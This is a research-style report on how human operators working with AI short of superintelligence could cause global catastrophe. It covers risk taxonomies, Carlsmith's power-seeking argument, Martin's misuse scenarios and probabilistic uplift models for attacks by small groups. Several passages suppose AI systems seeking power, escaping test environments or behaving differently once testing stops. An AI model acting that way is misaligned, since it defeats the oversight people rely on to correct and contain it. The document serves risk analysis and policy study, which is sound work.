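# Catastrophe from Human Operators Working with AI Short of Superintelligence

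## What the scenarios have in common and where the idea came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) that has no aims of its own and does not outperform people at everything could still contribute to a catastrophe if people supply what it lacks. Turchin and Denkenberger described one such case in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wrote that a biohacker could use narrow AI (software that may be superhuman, but only in one domain) to calculate which viral genomes would be most dangerous, make many such viruses and start several pandemics at once. By then, the genomes of many dangerous viruses were public, and the geneticist Craig Venter had presented a machine that could print a flu virus without human involvement.

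The software in this scenario does a calculation that the biohacker can't do. The biohacker wants a pandemic, pays for the equipment and does the physical work. Without the software, the biohacker would have a laboratory but wouldn't know what to make in it, and the software can't make anything itself.

Scenarios of this class meet three conditions:

1. The AI exceeds skilled humans in some domain that the outcome depends on, but not in nearly all domains. Such a system is a *sub-superintelligent AI*.
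2. Human operators supply something that the outcome needs, such as an aim, a judgement, physical access or legal authority. An *operator* is a person or organisation that directs an AI system, or decides on the basis of its output.
3. Neither the AI nor the operators would produce the outcome alone. The unit that produces it is the *human-AI system*, the two taken together.

The hardest requirement to check is that neither the operator nor the AI could have caused the catastrophe alone. A terrorist who already knows which pathogen to grow and uses a chatbot only to tidy his emails does not meet it, because the attack would go ahead anyway. In many cases, the operator will have a slim chance without the AI and a much better one with it. The requirement is then a matter of probability, and applying it takes an estimate of how likely the operator was to succeed unaided. The operator does not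 have to intend harm. An officer who believes a computer's false warning and gives an order because of it has supplied the authority that the computer lacked.

The class excludes the best-known story about AI catastrophe, in which a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain, pursues a goal of its own and takes over the world. It may need people's money and permission at first, but it can soon get its way without either. The class also excludes harm from an AI that acts without any operator's direction. For example, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step instruction) might escape a test environment and attack a hospital's computers. People would have built the agent and failed to secure the environment, but no operator would have chosen or approved the attack.

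The border of this class is not sharp. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala imagined an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The executives have stopped using their own judgement, but the company still cannot act without their signatures, so the case just barely falls inside the class.

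### How large a catastrophe has to be

Authors use the word "catastrophe" for anything from a few dozen casualties to human extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger counted only events that result in human extinction or the end of civilisation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people might survive in comfort. They insist that each endpoint needs its own argument. A financial crash or a regional war, however terrible, would not necessarily kill everyone, since people live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt.

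Sotala sets a lower threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a similar threshold of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order.

California's legislature chose a figure far smaller than ten million. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property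 damage, in a single incident. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same numbers.

The Act is also narrower than its low threshold suggests. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only to certain types of incident. One type is expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which would cover the biohacker. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that closely supervised an AI agent through a break-in at a power company would therefore fall outside the provision on cyberattacks, although it is a clear example of a human-AI system. The Act also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much of what a government might do with AI in war. A legislature that wants to regulate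 developers has reasons for these limits, but they don't suit a study of what people and AI can do together.

*Global catastrophe* here means serious harm on a world scale, usually judged by Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. *Existential catastrophe* means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Most documented cases of harm from human-AI systems fall far below the threshold for global catastrophe. They are good evidence of how such harm comes about, but much weaker evidence of how severe it could become.

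### Between unemployment and the paperclip maximizer

Turchin and Denkenberger wrote their classification because they were unhappy with the debate at the time, which they thought focused mostly on either mild harms such as unemployment or extinction through a "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence fixated on some random goal. Many of the risks in between had become "orphaned", meaning that the literature mentioned them but the debate left them out, sometimes because other risks were more fashionable and sometimes because opposing groups of researchers were in conflict.

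They sorted the catastrophes into a grid by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the catastrophe. The levels of power are narrow AI, "young" AI, which is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent, and "mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth. The cause can be humans, the AI, a bad relationship between the two, many agents interacting, or no agent at all. Power correlates with time, so people can use an AI's place on that axis to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. They can use the agency axis to decide where to aim prevention, whether at scientists, states, society as a whole or the machine.

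Two rows of the grid concern narrow AI. The earlier row covers the AI of 2018, which could play games and drive cars. Its entry under human error is an accident in critical infrastructure, and its entry under human terror is AI in dangerous biotechnology, where the biohacker scenario belongs. Another column is for people who "rationally" take risks. The word is in quotation marks because these people accept a small chance of disaster for personal profit and ignore what happens when many others do the same. The entry there is a decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. Unemployment is listed under the interaction of many agents, and AI that speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction is in the column for no agency.

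The later row covers "robotic brains", machines with some command of language and other skills, which Turchin and Denkenberger thought might appear as early as 2024 in cars, military drones and home robots. The entry for human error is a wrong command to a robotic army, and the entry for human terror is swarms of "slaughterbots", small drones that recognise people and kill them with explosives. Risk-takers adopt untested AI too early. Many agents produce an economy that carries on without humans, and an AI tool with no agency of its own produces a superaddictive drug. Only one entry in this row, ransomware that improves itself, falls under the AI's own agency, and the row for the AI of 2018 has no entry of that kind.

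The grid also has a column for AI "aligned with malevolent humans", but it has no entries for narrow AI, not even a terrorist using it. The column has entries only at higher levels of power, such as a doomsday weapon used for global blackmail. Turchin and Denkenberger evidently regarded narrow AI as an instrument and attributed whatever a terrorist does with it to the terrorist. Because narrow AI depends on people in this way, they concluded that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on it, and that one would have to control the people instead.

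The grid provides little evidence that any of these scenarios could happen, and Turchin and Denkenberger did not claim that it did. They left the relative probability of each risk to future work. They thought slaughterbots were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. They also judged that a computer virus with narrow AI would not cause an extinction-level event if it affected only one of the areas they had listed. That would require many such viruses to strike together, or a single one to reach almost every computer. The sorting is also sometimes inconsistent, as when they put technological unemployment on a list of topics they would not discuss and then gave it a cell. The grid's lasting contribution was to separate the question of whose agency is at work from the question of how intelligent the machine is.

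Sotala approached the same problem through the standard argument about superintelligence, in a post that previewed the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). The argument is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become superintelligent, and that a superintelligence could take over the world. But superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is supposed to provide the skills needed for a takeover. An AI with only those skills would be just as worrying. Sotala called them crucial capabilities and named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as likely ones.

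How much of such a capability is dangerous depends on the rest of the world. For example, good defences can reduce the risk from a given level of skill in biological warfare from major to modest. Sotala added that a person in the right office needs no superhuman skill, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could trigger a third world war. Sotala did not develop the point, but it suggests that legal authority can substitute for intelligence.

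The other half of the case concerned the size of the advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. An attack that killed most of humanity and also destroyed the attacker would not meet that definition, though it would clearly be a catastrophe. Sotala therefore proposed a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of ten million deaths. Events of that size deserve attention in themselves, and they could also lead to something worse by disrupting institutions and making coordination and long-term planning harder.

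Sotala's post is about an AGI that turns against its creators, and human operators appear in it mostly as people who let the AGI loose for profit, out of conviction or in desperation. The threshold and the crucial capabilities also apply to an AI that does as it is told, because they concern what an attack requires, whoever wants it. Sotala's discussion of when an AGI would decide to defect is not relevant to the human-AI case, where a person makes that decision.

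### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. *Misuse* is harm that the operator intends and the AI helps to bring about. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step of a causal chain, where a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. They called for a structural perspective as well. *Structural risk* arises when the incentives and systems of many actors interact, and no one actor's malice or error is sufficient to cause it.

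Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railway system of 1914. According to a prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. They saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, where AI that helps one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines could push the second state to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI takes part in the fighting.

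They also suggested telling the perspectives apart by imagining that the individual who seems to be at fault had behaved differently. If the danger would have dropped substantially, the case is one of misuse or accident. If it would have stayed about the same, because someone else in that position would have done much the same thing, the cause is structural.

Both pairs of writers discussed a fatal collision involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018, and their different perspectives led them to different explanations. Turchin and Denkenberger cited the safety driver, who had not kept her eyes on the road, as an instance of human error. They held that most accidents have one main contributor, where prevention should concentrate, and in this case they thought it clear that the AI needed to become better at recognising pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew on later investigations,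 which showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

On that account, better pedestrian recognition would have achieved little, and Turchin and Denkenberger chose the wrong fix because they looked for one main contributor. The crash was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives, and there is no need to choose between those labels. The three labels are best used as questions to ask about every case: did somebody want this, did something malfunction, and who was under pressure to take the risk?

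More has been written about the middle ground since then, but coverage is uneven. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers still underestimate AI-powered cyberwarfare because they have focused on loss of control. Most of the earlier overviews of catastrophic AI risk that Chin reviewed do have a heading for misuse, malicious use or something similar, but the joint contribution of people and machines gets less attention. Chin recognises a "combination of humans and AI" as a possible source of risk, yet classifies attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under "humans". That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it leaves out the machine's share of the work, which is the part that has changed.

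### Present systems and the word "superintelligence"

The leading AI systems of late 2026 fall short of superintelligence, and their abilities are uneven. They get near-complete scores on hard mathematics but still depend on people in long research tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the newest models as extremely good at particular things but nowhere near superintelligence as experts understand it. Such systems fit poorly on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale of power. They are much too broad for the rows for narrow AI, and they have too many weak spots to be described well as "above most humans". It is more useful to ask, for each task, whether the system beats skilled people at it.

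On 29 September 2026 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order applies to the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition includes a program that recommends films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a new legal definition. These changes do not affect the technical meaning of "superintelligence",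 which present systems do not meet.

Whether a system short of superintelligence can do great harm depends on more than its abilities. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a formula for effective power:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

In this formula, c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination with other systems and institutions, and η for the surrounding environment, including any controls in place. They don't define F or give the variables units, so nobody can calculate anything with it, and they don't claim that raising one variable always raises the risk. The formula is still useful as a checklist. Capability is the only item that can be measured by testing the model alone. Resources and authority usually come from people, as does much of the coordination.

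Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system can have serious effects without surpassing humans in every domain, but they do not think this shows that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone who claims that has to describe a credible path to a permanent outcome and explain why safeguards and recovery would fail. If the claim is about humans working with AI, the path also has to include what the humans and the AI each contribute.

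| Contribution | Comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | AI | Skill that the operator lacks, such as working out which genomes are dangerous |
| Speed | AI | Work that is finished before defenders or reviewers can respond |
| Copies | AI | The same skill in many places at once, where a human expert is one person |
| Aims | Human | A reason to do harm, or to accept the risk of it |
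| Money | Human | Computing power, materials, equipment and paid helpers |
| Physical access | Human | Hands in a laboratory or a way into a guarded site |
| Legal authority | Human | Orders that soldiers, officials and companies will carry out |

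## The argument that catastrophe does not need an AI with goals of its own

Most well-known arguments about AI and existential catastrophe put the aims in the machine. One of the most careful is that of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
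- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

Carlsmith's argument about these systems has six steps. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build them, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021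 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The definitions are broad. An AI has advanced capability if it can more or less fully automate the tasks in question, even if it is not superintelligent. A system can count as planning without a persistent goal, even if it plans only after someone gives it a task. Carlsmith counted MuZero, which learns how a game works and uses this knowledge to plan its moves. A language model that writes out a business plan on request does not count unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

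Strategic awareness is more demanding. A system that has it could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo does not qualify, because it models only the game of Go. Strategic awareness also differs from situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as an AI's awareness that it is an AI, and of whether it is in training or deployment. Situational awareness matters mostly for an AI that might behave differently once its developers stop testing it. An operator can do the strategic thinking for an AI that lacks strategic awareness.

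Carlsmith focused on systems with all three properties because they could seek power and work against anyone who wanted to stop them. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown, by comparison, is passive, even if contamination is hard to clean up. Carlsmith accepted that AI that didn't seek power could do a lot of harm, but he found it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the harm before it reached an existential scale.

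### Dividing the properties between people and AI

People already plan and already understand power. They might therefore supply what is missing from an AI that has only advanced capability. The argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe requires advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness somewhere in the human-AI system, but not necessarily in the AI.
2. Humans already have agentic planning and strategic awareness.
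3. AI may reach advanced capability before it has planning and strategic awareness of its own.
4. Some operators will seek harmful ends, or will fail to prevent them.
5. Therefore, a catastrophe could come before AI that is dangerous by itself.

None of this contradicts Carlsmith. He presented his argument as one of several versions of the worry, and he thought that systems without all three properties might have large effects on the world. His percentages are estimates only for AI that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, so they exclude the chance that a person will use an obedient AI to seek power.

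The first premise is the weakest as stated, because it holds for catastrophes that somebody causes on purpose but not for all catastrophes. A laboratory accident could start a pandemic without anyone having planned it or thought about power, and an officer who trusts a false warning may have no idea where his order will lead. The argument can still work, but only if it is adapted to each kind of operator.

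### Paperclips and Stuxnet

In the original story of the paperclip maximizer, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In an altered version, the AI is very good at optimising production but has no grasp of strategy. The strategy comes from a human operator who wants power. The operator breaks the project into steps the AI can carry out, makes the decisions that need judgement, hides the work from outsiders and runs the system on a larger and larger scale. In the end everyone, except perhaps the operator, is dead or permanently powerless.

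The altered story shows that the outcome doesn't depend on where the ambition comes from. If an AI could defeat the rest of the world with a certain set of skills and plans, then a person with the same skills and plans at his disposal could too. But the story doesn't show that anyone could be in that position. The operator needs an AI that is good at winning power, which makes the paperclips irrelevant, since skill at making them is not an obvious way to conquer the world. The story also leaves out the resistance. Other people would have AI as well, along with armies, police forces and courts, and the operator would have to beat all of them while making every strategic decision himself.

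An intelligence agency would be a more realistic operator. Suppose its AI is superb at hacking, manipulation and analysis but sets no goals. The staff use it to break into foreign governments' computers, distort what people believe and make other countries dependent on the agency. The staff also decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Such an agency would have the money, the staff and some of the legal authority that a lone operator lacks. But a successful intelligence operation falls far short of permanent control over humanity, and the example leaves out how the agency would get from one to the other.

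Supporters of the argument can point to a real case, Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States reportedly developed to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet had no goals. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning and coordinating, and the software then did damage they could not have done by hand.

Stuxnet shows that this division of labour can work, at least on the scale of damaged centrifuges. But it was not an AI system, and it is not evidence that the same mechanism could cause a catastrophe. The attack also took a state years of skilled work, which suggests that the human share was the bottleneck. Before a small group could do the same, AI would have to take over much of that share, including a good part of the planning, so this would no longer be a case of AI that does not plan.

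Turchin and Denkenberger also mentioned Stuxnet as an example of a very sophisticated virus a state might create for cyberwar. They expected such attacks to become more devastating as automation spread and left more dangerous hardware exposed. They also thought a virus with narrow AI, built to damage one enemy's infrastructure, might later strike the whole world, perhaps by accident. That may be right, but Stuxnet gives little support for it.

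### Dual use and the combined system

The argument is not new. People have long worried about dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already made malicious use one of its four categories of catastrophic AI risk. A sceptic might therefore call the conclusion obvious, but that would not refute it, and the history of dual-use technology supports it. Nuclear weapons have no plans or goals, but they have threatened the world for decades because of the plans and goals of the people who control them.

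Defenders of the argument can add that AI differs from older dual-use technologies. One system can help with research, hacking, persuasion and planning, while a bomb has one use. Copying the system costs almost nothing. It may also keep improving, so rules written for this year's version may not suit the next one.

These differences matter, but they all concern what the AI contributes. Copying software doesn't give an operator a laboratory, and a developer can restrict access to its best system for a while. Researchers have to measure how much an operator gains in practice, and the evidence on biological weapons in particular is still incomplete.

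Harm directed by a person is a different problem from the one Carlsmith warned about, although another critic might object that the operator and the AI together have all three of his properties. Carlsmith explicitly counted nations, corporations and similar groups as human agents, and added that this did not make them innocuous. More importantly, the difficult part of his argument is about AI whose objectives have gone wrong. When a person directs the harm, the AI may be doing exactly as it is told. Making AI more obedient would not solve that problem, and it could give a malicious operator a more reliable tool.

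The remedies also differ. Police can arrest an operator, companies can refuse access to a model, and investigators can look for messages and payments between people working together. None of this would correct the goals of an AI that had escaped human control. The distinction is therefore still useful, even though the point about the combined system is true.

### How much one operator can direct

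An operator who has to guide an AI through every important decision can direct only a limited number of systems at once, a limit that autonomous AI doesn't have. This difference helps to explain why human-directed AI is a separate problem, but also suggests that it may be a smaller one. Carlsmith made a similar point about organisations. A corporation can do far more than an individual, especially when people can work on parts of a task in parallel, but human abilities and values still constrain it.

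The limit matters more for some catastrophes than for others. A pathogen that spreads from person to person needs no direction after its release, so one operator could in principle make all the necessary decisions beforehand. Seizing and holding a country, by contrast, requires new decisions for as long as anyone resists. An operator could recruit people to share the work, but each of them might refuse or talk to the police.

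The other way around the limit is to let AI agents do more of the planning, with the operator setting a goal and approving a few major steps. This reduces the operator's workload, but it weakens the claim that the AI supplies only skill and the human supplies the plans. A defender of the argument cannot assume both that the AI needs close direction and that an operator can direct it on an enormous scale.

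### Whether the world could recover

Carlsmith expected people to contain ordinary harm because it does not resist them. But when a person uses AI to cause harm, that person can put up the resistance Carlsmith feared from the AI. A dictator who uses AI to stay in power will hide evidence, attack critics and prepare for attempts to remove him, even if the AI has no interest in power.

That answer is good for operators who want to keep what they have gained, but less convincing for everyone else. An operator who has made a mistake will usually want to fix it. Terrorists may have no way to continue after their first attack, and the survivors could rebuild. Even a global catastrophe that killed ten million people would leave most of humanity alive and most of its institutions intact.

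Supporters of the argument can respond that if one operator did take everything, the rest of humanity would have lost its future whether or not that operator survived. This is true by the definition of existential catastrophe, but it assumes that the operator has already succeeded. Sienicki and Sienicki require an explanation of why safeguards and recovery would fail, and the altered paperclip story does not provide one. The argument makes a much better case that people and AI could cause a global catastrophe than an existential one.

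### AI agents that already plan

The claim that AI may reach advanced capability before it can plan is harder to defend now than when it was made. It was doubtful even in 2021 by Carlsmith's definition, because game-playing programs already planned inside their games. The AI agents of 2026 carry out long tasks with computers and other tools, and some have done much of the work in cyberattacks. They may plan unreliably and have a patchy understanding of power, but it is no longer plausible to assume that only the human plans.

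There were reasons to expect a longer gap. Carlsmith noted that tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to need agentic planning, that specialised systems might get by without it, and that developers might avoid it because of its dangers. But planning is useful, and training an AI to plan may be the most efficient way to make it good at many other things. A summary of *The Simple Case for AI Catastrophe in Four Steps* predicts that economic and military incentives will turn many passive tools into agents that seek goals. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to remain for long at the level of the best human scientists. It also predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, which fits the uneven systems of late 2026.

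Developers could try to build AI that is highly capable but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", a system with general intelligence that would understand the world and draw inferences but have no goals or means to act in the world. Even if such a system worked, an operator might put its answers to harmful use, and a developer who chose this design could not make competitors choose it too.

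The argument should be revised to require only that the AI plans for its operator, not that it is unable to plan. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how human use of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) could lead to existential catastrophe. Martin found that these scenarios generally depend on two assumptions. Progress has to be gradual enough for people using AI to remain the main actors for years, and the AI has to be obedient or limited enough that its own misbehaviour does not overshadow theirs. An agent that plans a cyberattack at its operator's request satisfies both assumptions.

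With this repair, the relevant gap is between AI that could help people cause a catastrophe and AI that could and would cause one without them. The longer the gap, the more likely the human-directed catastrophe is to come first. If, purely for illustration, people directing AI had a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, the chance would be about 1% over a two-year gap and almost 10% over a twenty-year gap. The danger from operators would remain after the gap closed, since people could still misuse whichever AI systems obeyed them. A short gap is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim about timing than to the claim that such catastrophes are possible.

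### Four kinds of operator

The premise that some operators "will seek harmful ends, or will fail to prevent them" covers very different people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* separates intentional harm from reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, and Martin's scenarios also include operators who are mistaken or locked in competition. Martin calls all of these cases "misuse" because human decisions are the main cause. This report uses the word more narrowly.

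Martin sorted the scenarios by outcome, but they can equally well be grouped by motive. Plausibility and severity are each scored from 1 to 10. Plausibility is judged within an imagined world ten to twenty years ahead, and severity is the likelihood that the scenario would lead to an existential catastrophe if it happened.

| Operator | Martin's scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
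| Malicious | *21st Century Visigoths*: small groups obtain AI-designed bioweapons, cyberweapons and drones | 5 | 8 |
| Reckless | *Misaligned Metrics*: many companies rush out unreliable AI, which people then use for important decisions | 7 | 2 |
| Reckless | *Monolithic Monopoly*: a dominant AI company sells harmful products and blocks regulation | 6 | 3 |
| Mistaken | *Catalytic Conflict*: a false alarm from an AI monitoring system starts a nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
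| In competition | *The 60 Second War*: an arms race between the United States and China ends in a war worse than a nuclear one | 4 | 9 |

Martin says the scores come from initial intuition, not rigorous analysis. The report draws on a 2019 survey of AI researchers that is not much more reliable. In the median answers, about 40% of the probability fell on war, misuse and "other" scenarios, but the researchers' median confidence in their estimates was 2 out of 7. The scores are useful mainly because Martin explains what each scenario would require.

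The argument about malicious operators assumes that someone wants to do great harm, can get hold of a capable AI that works well, and can succeed with its help where he would otherwise fail. In Martin's story, a terrorist cell uses a stolen AI model to develop a virus, hides it in food and kills more than half of the world's population. The cell wants to break the power of the United States and its allies, but takes too little care to control the virus. Martin doubts that many people want to kill everyone, so even in this case the worst outcome comes partly from carelessness. The attackers would also have to outpace defenders, although governments have far more resources and might restrict the most dangerous tools after the first warnings.

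A reckless operator accepts a risk of harm for the sake of profit, fame or some public benefit. He need not intend harm, but he must be able to impose the risk on other people without being stopped. For example, a research team might publish an AI model for biology because it could speed up medicine, even though every other team thinks the model is too dangerous to release. The least cautious team then decides for everyone. Catastrophe follows only if somebody else turns the model into a weapon or the system fails in a way that kills people. Martin's reckless companies get high scores for plausibility because they continue existing business trends, and low scores for severity because there is no clear route from their bad products to mass death.

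A mistaken operator believes the AI is better than it is. People may trust it because it is fast or good at other tasks, but the damage comes from a weakness. In *Catalytic Conflict*, a Russian monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and mistakes the exercise for a real drone launch. NATO's leaders don't have time to check, so they strike first. The argument depends on an error that reaches somebody with authority, a failure to catch it, and an irreversible action. Human review often fails for reasons unrelated to malice. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that automated command systems might sometimes reduce the danger by making decisions more precise and considered.

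Competing operators could cause a catastrophe even if they want no harm, understand the danger and have AI that works as intended. In *The 60 Second War*, the United States and China both believe that a few months' lead in developing AGI could bring absolute dominance. They build new weapons and delegate military decisions to AI, and when China invades Taiwan the war escalates faster than people can follow. The severity score is high partly because Martin specified weapons worse than nuclear ones, while admitting that building them would take an "irrational" decision. Even so, the argument holds without a malicious leader or a faulty machine, as long as each side believes that falling behind is worse than the shared risk and has no agreement it can trust the other to keep. Replacing one leader with a more cautious one would not be enough, because a country that held back alone would still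 face the other side's weapons.

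## How AI help could let a small group cause mass death

In Martin's story about a terrorist cell, the attack works because a stolen AI model lets the cell do something that it otherwise couldn't. *Uplift* is the increase in an operator's chance of success that comes from AI help, compared with the same operator without it. If P₀ is the chance of success without AI and P₁ is the chance with it, there are two ways to express uplift:

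- as a difference: P₁ − P₀
- as a ratio: P₁ / P₀

Tripling a group's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds two percentage points, while tripling it from one in a million to three in a million adds almost nothing. The ratio is therefore a good measure of how much the AI helps, but not of how much danger it adds. The added danger depends on the difference between a group's chances with and without AI, and on how many groups try.

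A group can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually assign volunteers at random to work with or without AI and compare the results. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests, quotes a study led by the research organisation RAND, which defines uplift studies as measuring AI's effects on human performance "relative to a status quo". The status quo is usually internet access without AI, so the studies measure what AI adds to a search engine.

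### The chain model

To kill many people with a weapon that it has to make for itself, a group must complete several steps, and failure at any of them is enough to stop it. Its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step:

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here sᵢ is the chance of passing step i for a group that has already passed the earlier ones.

A hypothetical plan has five steps, three that depend on knowledge and two that depend on manual skill. If a group has a 0.5 chance of success at each step, its chance of completing the plan is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each knowledge step to 0.9 but doesn't help with the manual steps, the group's chance rises to 0.9³ × 0.5², or 18.2%. If the manual steps are much harder, with a chance of only 0.05 each, the same help raises the group's chance from 0.03% to 0.18%.

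| Chance at each hands-on step | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 18.2% | 15.1 points | 5.8 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.15 points | 5.8 | 0.25% |

The ratio is the same in both rows because the AI improves the same three steps by the same amount, but the difference is a hundred times larger in the top row. The ceiling is the group's chance of success if AI made all three knowledge steps certain. For the group in the bottom row, the ceiling is 0.25%, and AI could raise its chance beyond that only by also improving its hands-on work. If better guidance raised its chance at each hands-on step from 0.05 to 0.1, its overall chance with AI would rise from 0.18% to 0.73%.

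The number of groups matters because only one has to succeed. If N groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. For a hundred groups like the one in the bottom row, that chance is 3.1% without AI and 16.7% with it. AI might also increase N by making an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise have given up.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain model to ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with great resources. They assumed that power follows a power law, so that a few actors have far more of it than the rest, and that the chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous, because an attacker must succeed at every step and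 weak actors are more likely to fail at each one. When the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack, so a tool that removed whole steps would change who is dangerous as well as how dangerous they are.

The weakest part of Sandberg and Nelson's model is its assumption that the steps are independent. The formula is exact if each sᵢ is the chance that a group completes step i after completing the earlier ones. But analysts seldom know those chances, so they estimate each step separately, often as an average over all kinds of groups, and multiply the results.

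Assuming that the steps are independent can cause very large errors. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 0.9 chance of success at every step, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages again gives 3.1%. The true success rate is 29.5%, and nearly all the successes come from competent groups. AI that raises the chance of success at the knowledge steps to 0.9 doesn't help these groups, and the others still fail at the lab steps 99% of the time. Overall success rises only from 29.5% to 29.9%, whereas multiplying the averages would give a rise from 3.1% to 18.2%. In this example, assuming independence understates the danger and greatly overstates the effect of AI.

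### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups outside governments have tried to make biological weapons, so analysts often study Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult of the 1990s. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered by any non-state group. The cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, and it recruited some of Japan's most talented scientists.

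The cult's biological programme failed, but its chemists made a nerve agent, which members released in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Killing ten million people would take about 770,000 attacks with that death toll.

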